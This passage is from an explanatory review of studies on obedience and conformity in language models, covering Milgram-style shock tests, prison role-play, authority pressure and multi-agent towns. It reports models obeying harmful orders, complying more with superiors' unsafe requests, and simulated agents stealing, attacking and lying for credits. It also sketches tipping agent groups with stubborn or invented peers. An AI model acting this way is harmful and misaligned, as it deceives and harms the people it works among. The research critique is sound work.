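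The word "approached" also covers a wide range of behaviour. In the same condition, DeepSeek-V3's last press was button 7.4 on average, and Kimi K2.5's was 5.2. Both typically stopped before the learner asked for the experiment to end.

Neither model size nor age explains the spread. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reached the end in 11 runs, compared with 74 for the far larger DeepSeek-V3 and 183 for OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-20B. Differences in safety training could be part of the reason, but the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

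The scoring may also have made the gpt-oss models look more obedient than they are. When a reply contained no recognisable press or refusal, the program discarded it and prompted the model again, up to ten times. Between 32% and 62% of the two models' replies were invalid for this reason, depending on the model and condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these replies were refusals, though they have not checked.

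Suppose a model refuses in an unreadable form six times in ten and presses the button otherwise. The chance of ten unreadable replies in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the program would record a press more than 99% of the time. A real system that retries whenever a model's output doesn't fit the required format could turn a refusal into an action in the same way.

The researchers also report that models complied while expressing distress, as Milgram's participants had, but they have not counted how often this happened. Accounts of Milgram's experiment usually mention the distress, so a model could reproduce both the obedience and the distress from those accounts.

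### Obedience or momentum

Removing a model's earlier comments made the most difference. Runs reached the last button 36% of the time without the comments and 25% of the time with them. The change was largest for DeepSeek-V3, which never reached the last button when it made every choice itself and could see its comments, but reached it in more than half of the runs when it could not see them.

Each comment came after the word "PRESSED" or "REFUSE", so it could influence only later choices. Without the comments, the model's side of the conversation was mostly the word "PRESSED" repeated. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that models tend to continue such a pattern even after a change in the situation makes pressing unacceptable. They compare this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their values, which may have kept some of Milgram's participants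 going. In a model, ordinary text prediction could be enough to produce the same behaviour.

The result fits this hypothesis but doesn't establish it. A comment that expresses worry also gives the model text to continue, and it may remind the model why it hesitated. The researchers propose hiding the model's past actions from it, which should reduce compliance if the hypothesis is right.

Runs with forced presses reached the end 35% of the time, compared with 26% for runs without them. This difference seems to support the hypothesis too, but forced presses could raise the completion rate without influencing any of the model's decisions, because they halve the number of times it has to choose. A model that continues with a probability of 95% at each button, whatever came before, would complete twelve choices 54% of the time (0.95¹²) and six choices 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

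The shutdown threat hardly changed the completion rate (31% with it, 30% without). Models received the threat only after refusing five times, so the most obedient ones rarely got it.

All eight conditions had an experimenter giving orders, so it is hard to tell how much of the compliance depended on authority. In conformity tests, Hu and Qu found that most of the effect remained when they kept the repeated answers but removed the speakers. A similar control would replace the experimenter with a fellow participant who only suggests the next shock, or with a neutral prompt to continue. If models pressed as many buttons without the experimenter, authority would explain little of their compliance.

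### Guards and prisoners

In the Stanford prison study of 1971, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues assigned college students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and ended the study after guards abused prisoners. Critics have since disputed its methods and conclusions. In tests based on the study, the model itself holds the authority, and the pressure comes from what the model associates with that role.

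Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, had two copies of a model talk to each other, one as a guard and one as a prisoner. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The prompt could make the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, or leave their personalities open. Some prompts also told the agents that the research was inspired by the Stanford study, or warned them that the conversation might become abusive.

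The researchers generated 2,000 conversations with five open, instruction-tuned models. Mixtral and Mistral mixed up the roles or spoke out of turn in most of their conversations, so the researchers excluded both models and analysed the 1,200 conversations from Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2. Automatic classifiers scored each message for toxicity, harassment and violence.

The guard's personality had the most influence on abusive behaviour. The prisoner's goal had almost no effect on abuse but a much larger effect on persuasion. Prisoners played by Llama 3 persuaded the guard to grant extra yard time in 65% of valid conversations, but to let them escape in only 3%, and they usually didn't try to negotiate an escape.

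A model told to play an abusive guard is following its instructions when it behaves abusively. It is more interesting that abuse also appeared when the prompt specified no personalities. But the prompt still set the scene in a prison and told the guard to maintain order and control, and in many cases it mentioned the Stanford study or the risk of abuse. For any one pair of personalities, only 20 conversations per model included neither of these two hints. The hints could matter a lot, because a model told about the Stanford study can imitate its well-known events.

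This design also can't isolate the effect of safety training, because Campedelli and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training. A tuned model might abuse a prisoner because its safety training failed, or because its instruction tuning made it good at staying in character.

*Algorithmic Authority* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports 34,560 interactions in which GPT-5.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 played guards or prisoners with assigned personalities. Guards behaved far more harshly than prisoners in all four models. Guards with authoritarian personalities were harsher still, but less so in Claude, and the preprint attributes most of the difference between Claude and the other models to Claude's safety training.

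Inconsistencies in the preprint give good reason not to rely on these results. It dates its collection of Gemini 3 Pro data to September 2025, but Google did not release the model until that November. In one place it attributes 26% of Claude's weaker response to a narrower range of behaviour, but its own calculation gives 42%. For GPT-5.1, it reports a standardised difference between guards and prisoners of 2.89, but its averages and spreads imply about 3.4.

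The method would be a problem even if the numbers were sound. Each model's prompt included an instruction to stay in character, and the software regenerated replies that broke character, so it may have replaced some refusals with replies in which the model played a harsh guard. The study also did not test a version of Claude without safety training, so it could not have measured the effect of that training.

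### Requests from a superior

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested authority in more ordinary settings. They gave pairs of agents jobs of different rank, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent then made an unsafe request from a standard test set, and a separate model judged whether the other agent complied. The table shows the compliance rates.

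| Model | Request from the lower-ranked agent | Request from the higher-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models complied with harmful requests more often when the requests came from a superior. The increase was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, or 29% to 61% in relative terms. The models still refused about nine in ten harmful requests from superiors.

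The judge agreed with human annotators in only about 80% of cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. But errors equally common in both conditions would not explain why the difference had the same direction in every model.

Swapping the ranks also changes who receives the request, so when the teacher asks, the model that has to refuse is playing a principal. Models might portray principals as more careful about rules than teachers, whoever is asking. Vijjini and colleagues could have separated the effect of the requester's rank from that of the recipient's role by keeping the teacher as the recipient and having either a principal or another teacher make the request. This would also have compared authority with peer pressure directly.

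The same study measured authority bias, the tendency to give a statement more weight because someone of high status makes it. In all six models, persuaders of higher rank changed the other agent's mind more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 points. This gap was smaller in the three largest models. The gap in harmful compliance showed no such pattern and was widest in GPT-4.1. A more capable model may be better at judging an argument on its merits without necessarily being less inclined to obey.

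Longer conversations did not make the models more compliant. GPT-5's compliance with superiors was 7.6% at the fifth turn and 7.1% at the fifteenth. This need not contradict the idea that obeying makes models more likely to keep obeying in a Milgram test, where each order is only slightly worse than one the model has already obeyed.

### Comparing the old and new Milgram tests

Set side by side, the two main Milgram studies seem to show a large fall in obedience after developers introduced modern safety training.

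| | Aher and colleagues | Pihlakas and Dagohoy |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Narrates a named participant | Answers as the teacher |
| Shock levels | 30 | 12 |
| How a refusal counts | A second prompt classifies the narrated action | A program looks for set words and retries unclear replies |
| Runs that reached the end | 75% | 20% (closest condition) |

Two of the changes should have made the newer result higher, because twelve levels give a model fewer chances to refuse than thirty, and retrying unclear replies tends to turn refusals into button presses. The change from narrating to acting is a more likely cause of the fall, since a model can accurately describe an obedient participant and still refuse to press the button itself.

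The 20% rate also depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. In that condition LFM2 went to the end in 28 of 30 runs, while six models never did. Without the three most obedient models, the rate would be 2 in 240, or under 1%. An average over a different set of current models could therefore show almost any change since 2022.

Milgram's experiment is also so famous that models may recognise it, which makes their results harder to interpret. A model that does might reproduce the well-known result and continue to the maximum shock, or it might see a test of conscience and refuse, as a well-read person would today. Familiarity could therefore raise obedience in one generation of models and lower it in the next, even if their safety training were the same.

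Running the same script on successive checkpoints of one model would remove most of these differences. Testing a copy with its refusals removed would also be useful, because the Milgram test, unlike most conformity tests, includes instructions a model could refuse.

### Are the models only playing a part?

A common objection to all these experiments is that the model knows nobody is getting hurt and is only acting out a scene. This is clearly true of Aher and colleagues' test, in which the model was prompted to write a story about someone else. The objection also partly applies to the prison studies, because their prompts assign the model a character.

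The Milgram test with 11 models is harder to classify because a button press can't show whether a model took the shocks as real, or possibly real, as Pihlakas and Dagohoy intended. One of the models, gpt-oss-120B, conformed in Bose's test only when the prompt named Asch's experiment, so it may also have been re-enacting a famous experiment in the Milgram test.

Kimi K2.5 stopped in all 240 runs, while LFM2 went to the end in 230. This difference would be unexpected if every model had treated the shocks as harmless fiction. Kimi may have treated the harm as more serious, or it may just be less willing to act out cruelty. The score combines a model's willingness to do harm with its willingness to play the role, and safety training could affect either.

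Behaviour in role-play can still cause harm, because developers routinely deploy agents by assigning them a role in the system prompt, as with Penny, the purchasing assistant. When such an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, the effect is the same whether or not the model is playing a part. The important question is whether a model that obeys in an obvious re-enactment would also obey in a realistic deployment.

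Researchers could test this by giving an agent ordinary work with tools that appear real, and having a supervisor order a series of increasingly harmful steps. The prompt would label the situation as fictional in one version but not in another. If the model obeyed only in the fictional version, role-play would be a good explanation. If it obeyed equally often in both, the label made no difference, though the model might still have suspected a test. A third version, in which a colleague of equal rank suggests the same steps, would show how much the supervisor's authority increased obedience.

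## Groups made up of aligned agents

In the Milgram and Asch tests, a script supplied the pressure on the model. In a group made up entirely of AI agents, each agent's answer adds to the pressure on the others. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so it remains unclear whether a group of copies of a model will keep a position that the model favours.

### Fifty copies of one model

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, formed groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same model. The agents chose between two positions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the positions the other 49 supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own last choice, and the prompt gave them no reason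 to agree. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions. Most pairs were political, but a few were harmless, such as cats and dogs. An earlier study of majority-following used much the same procedure with arbitrary letters, where a model has little preference for the majority to override.

One pair set "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification, some groups stayed there and others moved to self-identification. When 45 started on it, nearly all the groups stayed. On the energy pair, Gemma's groups moved to renewable energy from every starting point. Groups of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on either side of the gender pair.

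De Marzo and colleagues call a group collectively misaligned when it settles on the opposite of the position it would reach from an even split. The definition compares a group only with its own usual behaviour. If a model prefers tea, a group of its copies that settles on coffee is collectively misaligned.

### Majority force and intrinsic bias

One formula fits the choices of almost all the models on almost all the pairs:

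P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

- P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses position A.
- m is A's lead in the group, (supporters of A − supporters of B) ÷ all agents. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to +1, when everyone supports A.
- β is the majority force, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the group. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random.
- h is the intrinsic bias. It is positive if the model favours A and negative if it favours B.
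- tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1.

An agent is undecided when m = −h. A bias of 0.1 towards A therefore cancels out when 55% of the group supports B, and a bias of 0.4 cancels out when 70% does.

Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and with an outside field. The formula can also be written in terms of the lead and push that explained why single models switch answers. The log odds of choosing A are 2β(m + h), where 2βh is A's lead in an evenly split group and 2βm is the group's push. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the lead is 0.4 and a unanimous group's push has a strength of 4.

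### When a majority can hold out against the bias

Suppose the agents favour A, so h is positive, but most of the group currently supports B. Let x be B's lead, so x = −m. The group stays as it is when the average new choice matches its current make-up:

m = tanh(β(m + h)), or equally x = tanh(β(x − h))

Solving for h gives:

h = x − artanh(x)/β

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. A majority for B can sustain itself only if some x between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation, so the largest bias it can override is the highest value the right-hand side reaches. The slope of that side is 1 − 1/(β(1 − x²)), which is zero when x² = 1 − 1/β. Writing s for this value of x gives the condition for a trap:

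|h| < s − artanh(s)/β, where s = √(1 − 1/β) and β > 1

If β is 1 or less, the right-hand side is at most zero for all positive x, so no majority can persist against the bias.

For β = 2, s is about 0.71 and artanh(s) about 0.88, so the limit is 0.71 − 0.44 = 0.27. If 95% of the agents in a group support B and the bias towards A is 0.1, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 3.9%. That is less than the 5% who already support A, so B's majority grows until it reaches about 97%. With a bias of 0.4, the probability is 11.9%, so A gains supporters and eventually becomes the majority. With the smaller bias, a run of chance choices would eventually end B's majority in a finite group, but this can take a very long time.

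A stronger majority force raises the limit. At β = 4, the limit is about 0.54, so the group can also override the bias of 0.4. A bias above 1 is safe at any β, because even a unanimous group can't cancel it.

The condition held for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, had a weaker majority force and fewer pairs in the trap region. De Marzo and colleagues say the vulnerability affects most of the pairs they tested, but this is not true of GPT-5 mini.

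To check the theory, the researchers drew 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten groups per pair, each starting with 95% of its agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated limit separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that recovered.

The shares depend on the set-up. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers. Five wordings of the prompt gave the same S-shaped curve, but some changed β and h enough to move a pair into or out of the trap region. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed level or rose as groups grew, and the bias tended to shrink, so large groups may be somewhat easier to trap.

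A list of 49 agents also repeats the majority's position dozens of times. De Marzo and colleagues did not test the repeated text without the agents, so β may partly measure a response to repetition, like the one Hu and Qu found.

### Tipping a group with stubborn agents

A group that starts elsewhere can also get trapped on the disfavoured side. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always supported one position, and later removed them. Adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents moved the group to the disfavoured side of the gender pair, and it stayed there after they left. On an energy pair, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

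The same theory predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to tip the group, because they change the majority that each ordinary agent sees. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the tipping point is about 28 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones, or 15 in a group of 50. With h = 0.4, it is about 72 per 100, and the group recovers once the stubborn agents leave. Measured tipping points were close to the predictions on average, though individual pairs varied. In some cases, fewer than 10 stubborn agents per 100 were enough.

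An attacker may not need that many, because each agent responds to the majority it sees. A few accounts that post constantly, or a list of invented peers pasted into a prompt, could have the same effect.

### Where the bias comes from

De Marzo and colleagues present their result as a warning that aligning each agent doesn't guarantee an aligned group. The formula supports this only if h represents a value developers wanted the model to have, but h represents any position the model favours, whatever the reason. A preference for cats almost certainly doesn't come from safety training, and a preference for renewable energy could come from pretraining text, raters' tastes or safety training.

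Most pairs of models had similar leanings across topics, which the researchers attributed to overlapping training text and similar alignment goals. All nine models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of training text from those of alignment. The researchers also measured h within the group task, and a model might favour something else when a user simply asks for its opinion.

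The scoring could hide an effect of safety training. When a reply named neither position, the program discarded it and kept the agent's previous position. If a model had learned to avoid taking sides on politics, its refusals would preserve the existing majority, and the group would look trapped even though no agent had endorsed either position.

Fitting β and h to successive checkpoints of one model would be a good way to study the effects of training. A stage that increased the bias towards a desired position would make groups harder to trap, while one that increased the majority force would make it easier. The list of positions should include some that safety training clearly covers. A model may prefer to refuse to help build a weapon so strongly that no majority could override it, but none of the 100 pairs offered such a choice.

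### Group size and the naming game

Groups can also develop a preference that their members don't show when tested alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026), agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. They gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and nobody told it how large the group was.

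An agent with a five-meeting memory can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers therefore recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each state, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups without calling the model again. Simulations of smaller groups that did call the model gave closely matching results. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on eleven pairs of words with social meaning.

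In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. Some groups strengthened a preference that single agents already had. Others developed a new preference. For example, GPT-4o agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" usually agreed on "African". In a few cases, the group reversed the initial preference. Llama agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

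The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o's groups agreed on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can fill most of the agents' memories with one word in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where a slight but consistent tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

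This result differs from that of De Marzo and colleagues, whose groups could end on either side, because the starting points were different. Agents in the naming game begin with empty memories, while the trapped groups began with a majority. Flint and colleagues also calculated that, for some models and word pairs, either word would be stable once everyone used it, so a large group that began with the less favoured word might keep it.

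Their results can't be used to judge safety training. They use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values, and they say they can't separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and the prompt. The prompt also asked the model to predict, as an outside observer, what "Player 1" would do, partly to avoid triggering safety behaviour. A model that would refuse to choose between "Black" and "White" for itself might readily make that prediction.

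Even so, the naming game shows a weakness in testing models one at a time. GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", while groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her". The difference came from how the models responded to a history of meetings, which a test on a fresh conversation doesn't measure.

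### Private objections and public agreement

A group can appear to agree on something that most of its members oppose. One cause is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, where people go along with a norm because each wrongly believes that the others accept it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) tried to produce pluralistic ignorance in groups of 20 agents discussing a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompt gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy and the other four agents reasons to support it.

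The 16 opponents also read that others seemed to support the policy, and had the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". Eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each of two rounds. YS counted an opponent as conforming if its public statement was supportive or neutral, based on a list of keywords. An added speaker then voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them, and two more rounds followed.

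YS ran 100 scenarios with each of eight models, then repeated them without the statement about others' support, without the goal of fitting in, and without either. For the full prompt, the last column shows how often open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the added speaker objected.

| Model | Full prompt | No statement about support | No goal of fitting in | Neither | Opposition spread |
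|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 62.7% | 52.4% | 53.3% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 97.4% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 69.1% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 84.1% | 65.2% | 66.1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 79.3% | 72.4% | 70.1% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91.9% | 90.1% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 74.9% | 55.4% | 52.4% | 9% |
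| Kimi K2.7 | 93.7% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 91.6% | 0% |

YS goes too far in concluding that conformity comes from the interaction between agents and not from instructions. Its evidence is that more than half of the opponents still conformed when both cues were removed. But the shortened prompt still labelled the agent's objection "YOUR PRIVATE BELIEF", which suggests keeping it private. It also still described who had endorsed the policy. In one scenario, this description included a warning that opposing a ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers could look like being against the environment.

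The experiment also lacks a condition in which an opponent speaks publicly with no one else present. The first speaker in each discussion had not heard anyone else, so comparing first speakers with later ones would have been a simple way to estimate the group's influence. DeepSeek conformed more when YS removed the cues to conform, which shows how unpredictable the prompt's effect can be.

Counting neutral statements as conformity could inflate the rates, because a polite question about costs may contain none of the listed words. For GPT-4o-mini, however, a manual check suggested that the keywords undercounted conformity, since human readers found it in 70.1% of cases and the keyword method in 57.8%. YS did not report this check for the other seven models, and a model with a more diplomatic style could score quite differently.

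In Asch's experiments, one truthful partner removed most of the conformity. In groups of aligned agents, a single objector rarely changed the discussion, although the objector spoke only after the group had formed an apparent consensus. Claiming that several people privately shared the concerns worked better, and in Llama the rate at which opposition spread rose from 9% to 47%. Saying that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed was less effective, at 36%. Kimi's groups did not shift under any of the three messages.

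YS found that conformity was unrelated to general capability, and suggests on that basis that alignment procedures and safety tuning shape how much a model conforms. But it tested only eight models from six developers, so many other explanations are possible. If safety training had made the models reluctant to voice controversial views, they should have conformed most on politics, but they conformed least on politics (78%) and most on personal relationships (96%). The prompt also assigned the opposition, so the experiment shows how agents handle a view they have been given, which may differ from how they handle a value acquired in training.

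### Moral judgments in groups of six

Moral questions come closer to the values that developers try to train. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to rate their agreement with 90 moral statements from 1 to 7. Some statements defended harming a few people for the greater good, and others demanded personal sacrifice for strangers. Each model answered alone and then in groups of six, either six copies of one model or one copy of each. Group members saw one another's answers and reasons over four rounds.

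For most models, the answers agents gave alone did not reliably predict the group's answers. Groups often moved towards the ends of the scale, so that mild disagreement became stronger. This also happens in some human discussions, but here it may simply result from answering repeatedly. Agents in a group answered four times, while agents alone answered once, and Erisken and colleagues did not test whether a lone model also becomes more extreme over repeated answers.

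They also chose a prompt that led most groups to a single answer by the fourth round. It told agents to consider the others' responses and allowed them to switch answers if another agent's reasoning was stronger. The amount of agreement is therefore weak evidence of how readily these models would converge under a different prompt.

A language model judge classified the reasons agents gave. It found appeals to the group's view in 62.8% of relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 42.7% from Llama 3.1 8B, 24.8% from GPT-4o-mini and 0.2% from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. These figures cover only the reasons the models stated, so Gemini could have moved just as far towards the group without mentioning it.

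In another version, a supervisor relayed summaries between agents that could not see each other. When the researchers told the supervisor to talk the agents out of their first answers, appeals to peers rose from 28.5% to 43.9%, while the judge found open deference to the supervisor in only 0.3% of responses. The supervisor controlled what each agent heard about the others and was also told to bring them to one answer, so it may have used the others' opinions as its main argument.

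Erisken and colleagues reversed each statement and the scale together, so a model with a settled view should have given the same number. On the statements about causing harm, most models changed their answers substantially, and some crossed from one side of neutral to the other. The researchers suspect that intensive training against harm makes models react to the first harm a statement mentions, but they did not test this explanation. The changed answers still weaken the comparison between individuals and groups, because a model whose view depends on word order has no firm position for a group to override.

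### Five simulated towns

The most widely reported experiment on groups of agents comes from Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had jobs, could pass laws at a town hall, and had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Four towns each ran on a different model, and a fifth used all four. The company's post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the totals.

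| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The totals cover different lengths of time because all the Grok agents were dead after about four days and all the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), an article in Fortune, presented the experiment as five simulations and called Claude the safest. The company actually ran each town "several" times, without saying how many, and published figures from one representative run of each. It reports that the overall pattern was the same in every run.

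This is best read as a case report. One run can show that a town of agents may collapse or turn violent, but not how often. As with Kopel's agents, the whole group of ten counts as one observation. Repeated runs with the same pattern would be better evidence, but how much better depends on how many there were. If "several" meant three, three orderly Claude towns would still be compatible with disorder in up to 71% of runs, by the method used earlier for Kopel's network.

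Emergence AI designed the simulation, counted the crimes and published the results itself, and it uses its post to argue that developers should adopt a kind of safety architecture. The company has released its prompts and logs so others can check the results. Some of the numbers need checking, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations in the mixed town, while the post's total is 352. Akkil and colleagues say they make no causal claims about the models or statistical claims about their ranking.

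The post also claims that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when placed with other agents, and infers that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. According to the paper, the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions (0.04%). One agent committed all three, two of which were thefts. Another run could easily have produced none.

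Agents running on the same model also behaved very differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114 and 102 violations, and the third committed three. Because copies of one model can differ that much, three violations by a single Claude agent are very weak evidence of how living among other models affects Claude's behaviour.

Grok agents changed the most, and in the other direction. They broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. The drop could also reflect less retaliation, since Grok agents had more attacks to respond to when they lived among themselves. The two rates also cover different periods, because the Grok town lasted only four days.

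The crime count includes only punching, stealing and arson committed with dedicated tools, whose descriptions included a reminder that the rules prohibited these acts. Lying required no special tool, and Claude's town had the most confirmed deceptions. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which its agents begged for credits by claiming to have none when records showed they had some. The Gemini town had five confirmed deceptions and the Grok town four. A possible explanation is that safety training discourages actions labelled as crimes more than ordinary dishonesty, but the models differ in too many other ways to test that here.

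The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed none of its 12 confirmed deceptions. At the rate in the Claude-only town, they would have committed three or four over the same period. With so few agents, this is weak evidence that being in a mixed town improved Claude's behaviour, just as the three violations are weak evidence that it made Claude's behaviour worse.

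## Tuned models as stand-ins for human groups

Social scientists have begun to use language models in place of human participants, for example to try out a survey or estimate how the public will react to a policy. They need a model to reproduce what people do, including the prejudice, hostility and stubborn dissent that developers train assistants to avoid. The town that Emergence AI simulated with Claude agents had no crime, so it is of little use to a criminologist, though it may reassure a developer.

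If tuning suppresses these traits, a simulated group will look calmer and more united than a human one. Even a modest bias in each agent can have a large effect on the group. Suppose 30% of a town's residents oppose a new housing estate, but a tuned model playing a resident opposes it only 5% of the time. The chance of having no opponents in a group of twelve would be about 1.4% for randomly chosen residents (0.7¹²) and about 54% for agents (0.95¹²). Unanimity strongly affected conformity in Asch's experiments, so a simulation without dissenters may also misrepresent how everyone else behaves.

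Refusals can remove dissent too. Suppose a researcher assigns 30 of 100 agents a hostile view of a neighbouring group, and 12 of the 30 refuse to express it. Discarding the refusals lowers the hostile share from 30% to about 20% (18 of 88).

### Predicting what people chose

Post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting human choices, according to Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every choice they made. At each choice, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to what the person actually did:

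Loss = −log P(what the person did)

They averaged this loss over all the choices, so a lower score means a better fit. The score penalises overconfidence as well as wrong guesses. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives A 95% has a loss of 0.93, because it gives only 5% to the option that 30% of people choose.

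In nearly every comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, the base model fitted human choices better than the models its developer had made from it. Measured as Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), the average loss of fit was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These losses are consistent but small, since by the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect.

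The prompt format doesn't explain the difference. The researchers left out the markers that chat models normally see. This omission might have favoured the base models, but the tuned models did even worse with the markers included.

The gap was wider in newer models. For Alibaba's instruction-tuned models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved. This trend comes from a single developer, and Alibaba has not released the larger base models of its latest generations, so the averages may cover models of different sizes.

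Tuned models might fit worse only because their answers vary less than people's. Binz and colleagues checked this by counting how often each model's most probable choice matched the person's. In the example above, both models favour A, so both would match people's choices 70% of the time despite their different losses. If tuning had only made models more certain, this match rate would have stayed the same or risen. It fell, so tuning must also have changed which choices the models favoured. The check doesn't show how much each change worsened the fit.

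Psych-201 contains little data on social behaviour. Of the roughly 110 datasets it adds to its predecessor, Psych-101, seven are economic games, two concern moral judgment and one social influence on risk-taking. Most of the others test people individually, on tasks such as learning which option gives the highest reward or deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Tuning reduced fit least on economic games, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks, according to a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. The overall result is therefore a poor measure of how much tuning distorts a simulated group.

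### Questions that divide people

A group's range of opinion matters more for social simulation than any one person's choice. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on predicting it. They combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and similar questions, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model reads a question and a description of the population, then estimates what share of people chose each option. In simplified form, the score is:

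Score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human shares ÷ an even split's distance from them)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that divides people evenly among the options scores 0. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and tuning became harmful when disagreement reached about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (the answers are evenly spread). On a question with two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76% to 24%. Tuning therefore hurt most on the questions where a realistic simulation would show the most disagreement.

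Hu and colleagues attribute this to the goals of training. Pretraining rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people write, while preference training and reinforcement learning reward it for concentrating on the responses that score best. In a statistical breakdown of the effect, tuning lowered models' scores by 1.74 points by narrowing their answers, but raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, probably by making the models better at following instructions. Tuned models were therefore better simulators than their base models on average, although small ones often were not.

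Some of this pattern could appear even if base models had learned nothing about human disagreement. A model that can't predict the answer spreads its probability evenly across the options, which is nearly right when people are evenly split but badly wrong when they agree. The best base model scored only 15.9, so this effect may explain part of the base models' advantage on divisive questions.

SimBench also got predictions from the two kinds of model in different ways. It read the probability of each option directly from base models. It asked tuned models to write out percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, because this gave much better predictions than reading their probabilities. A tuned model can apparently describe a divided public even when its own answers vary far less.

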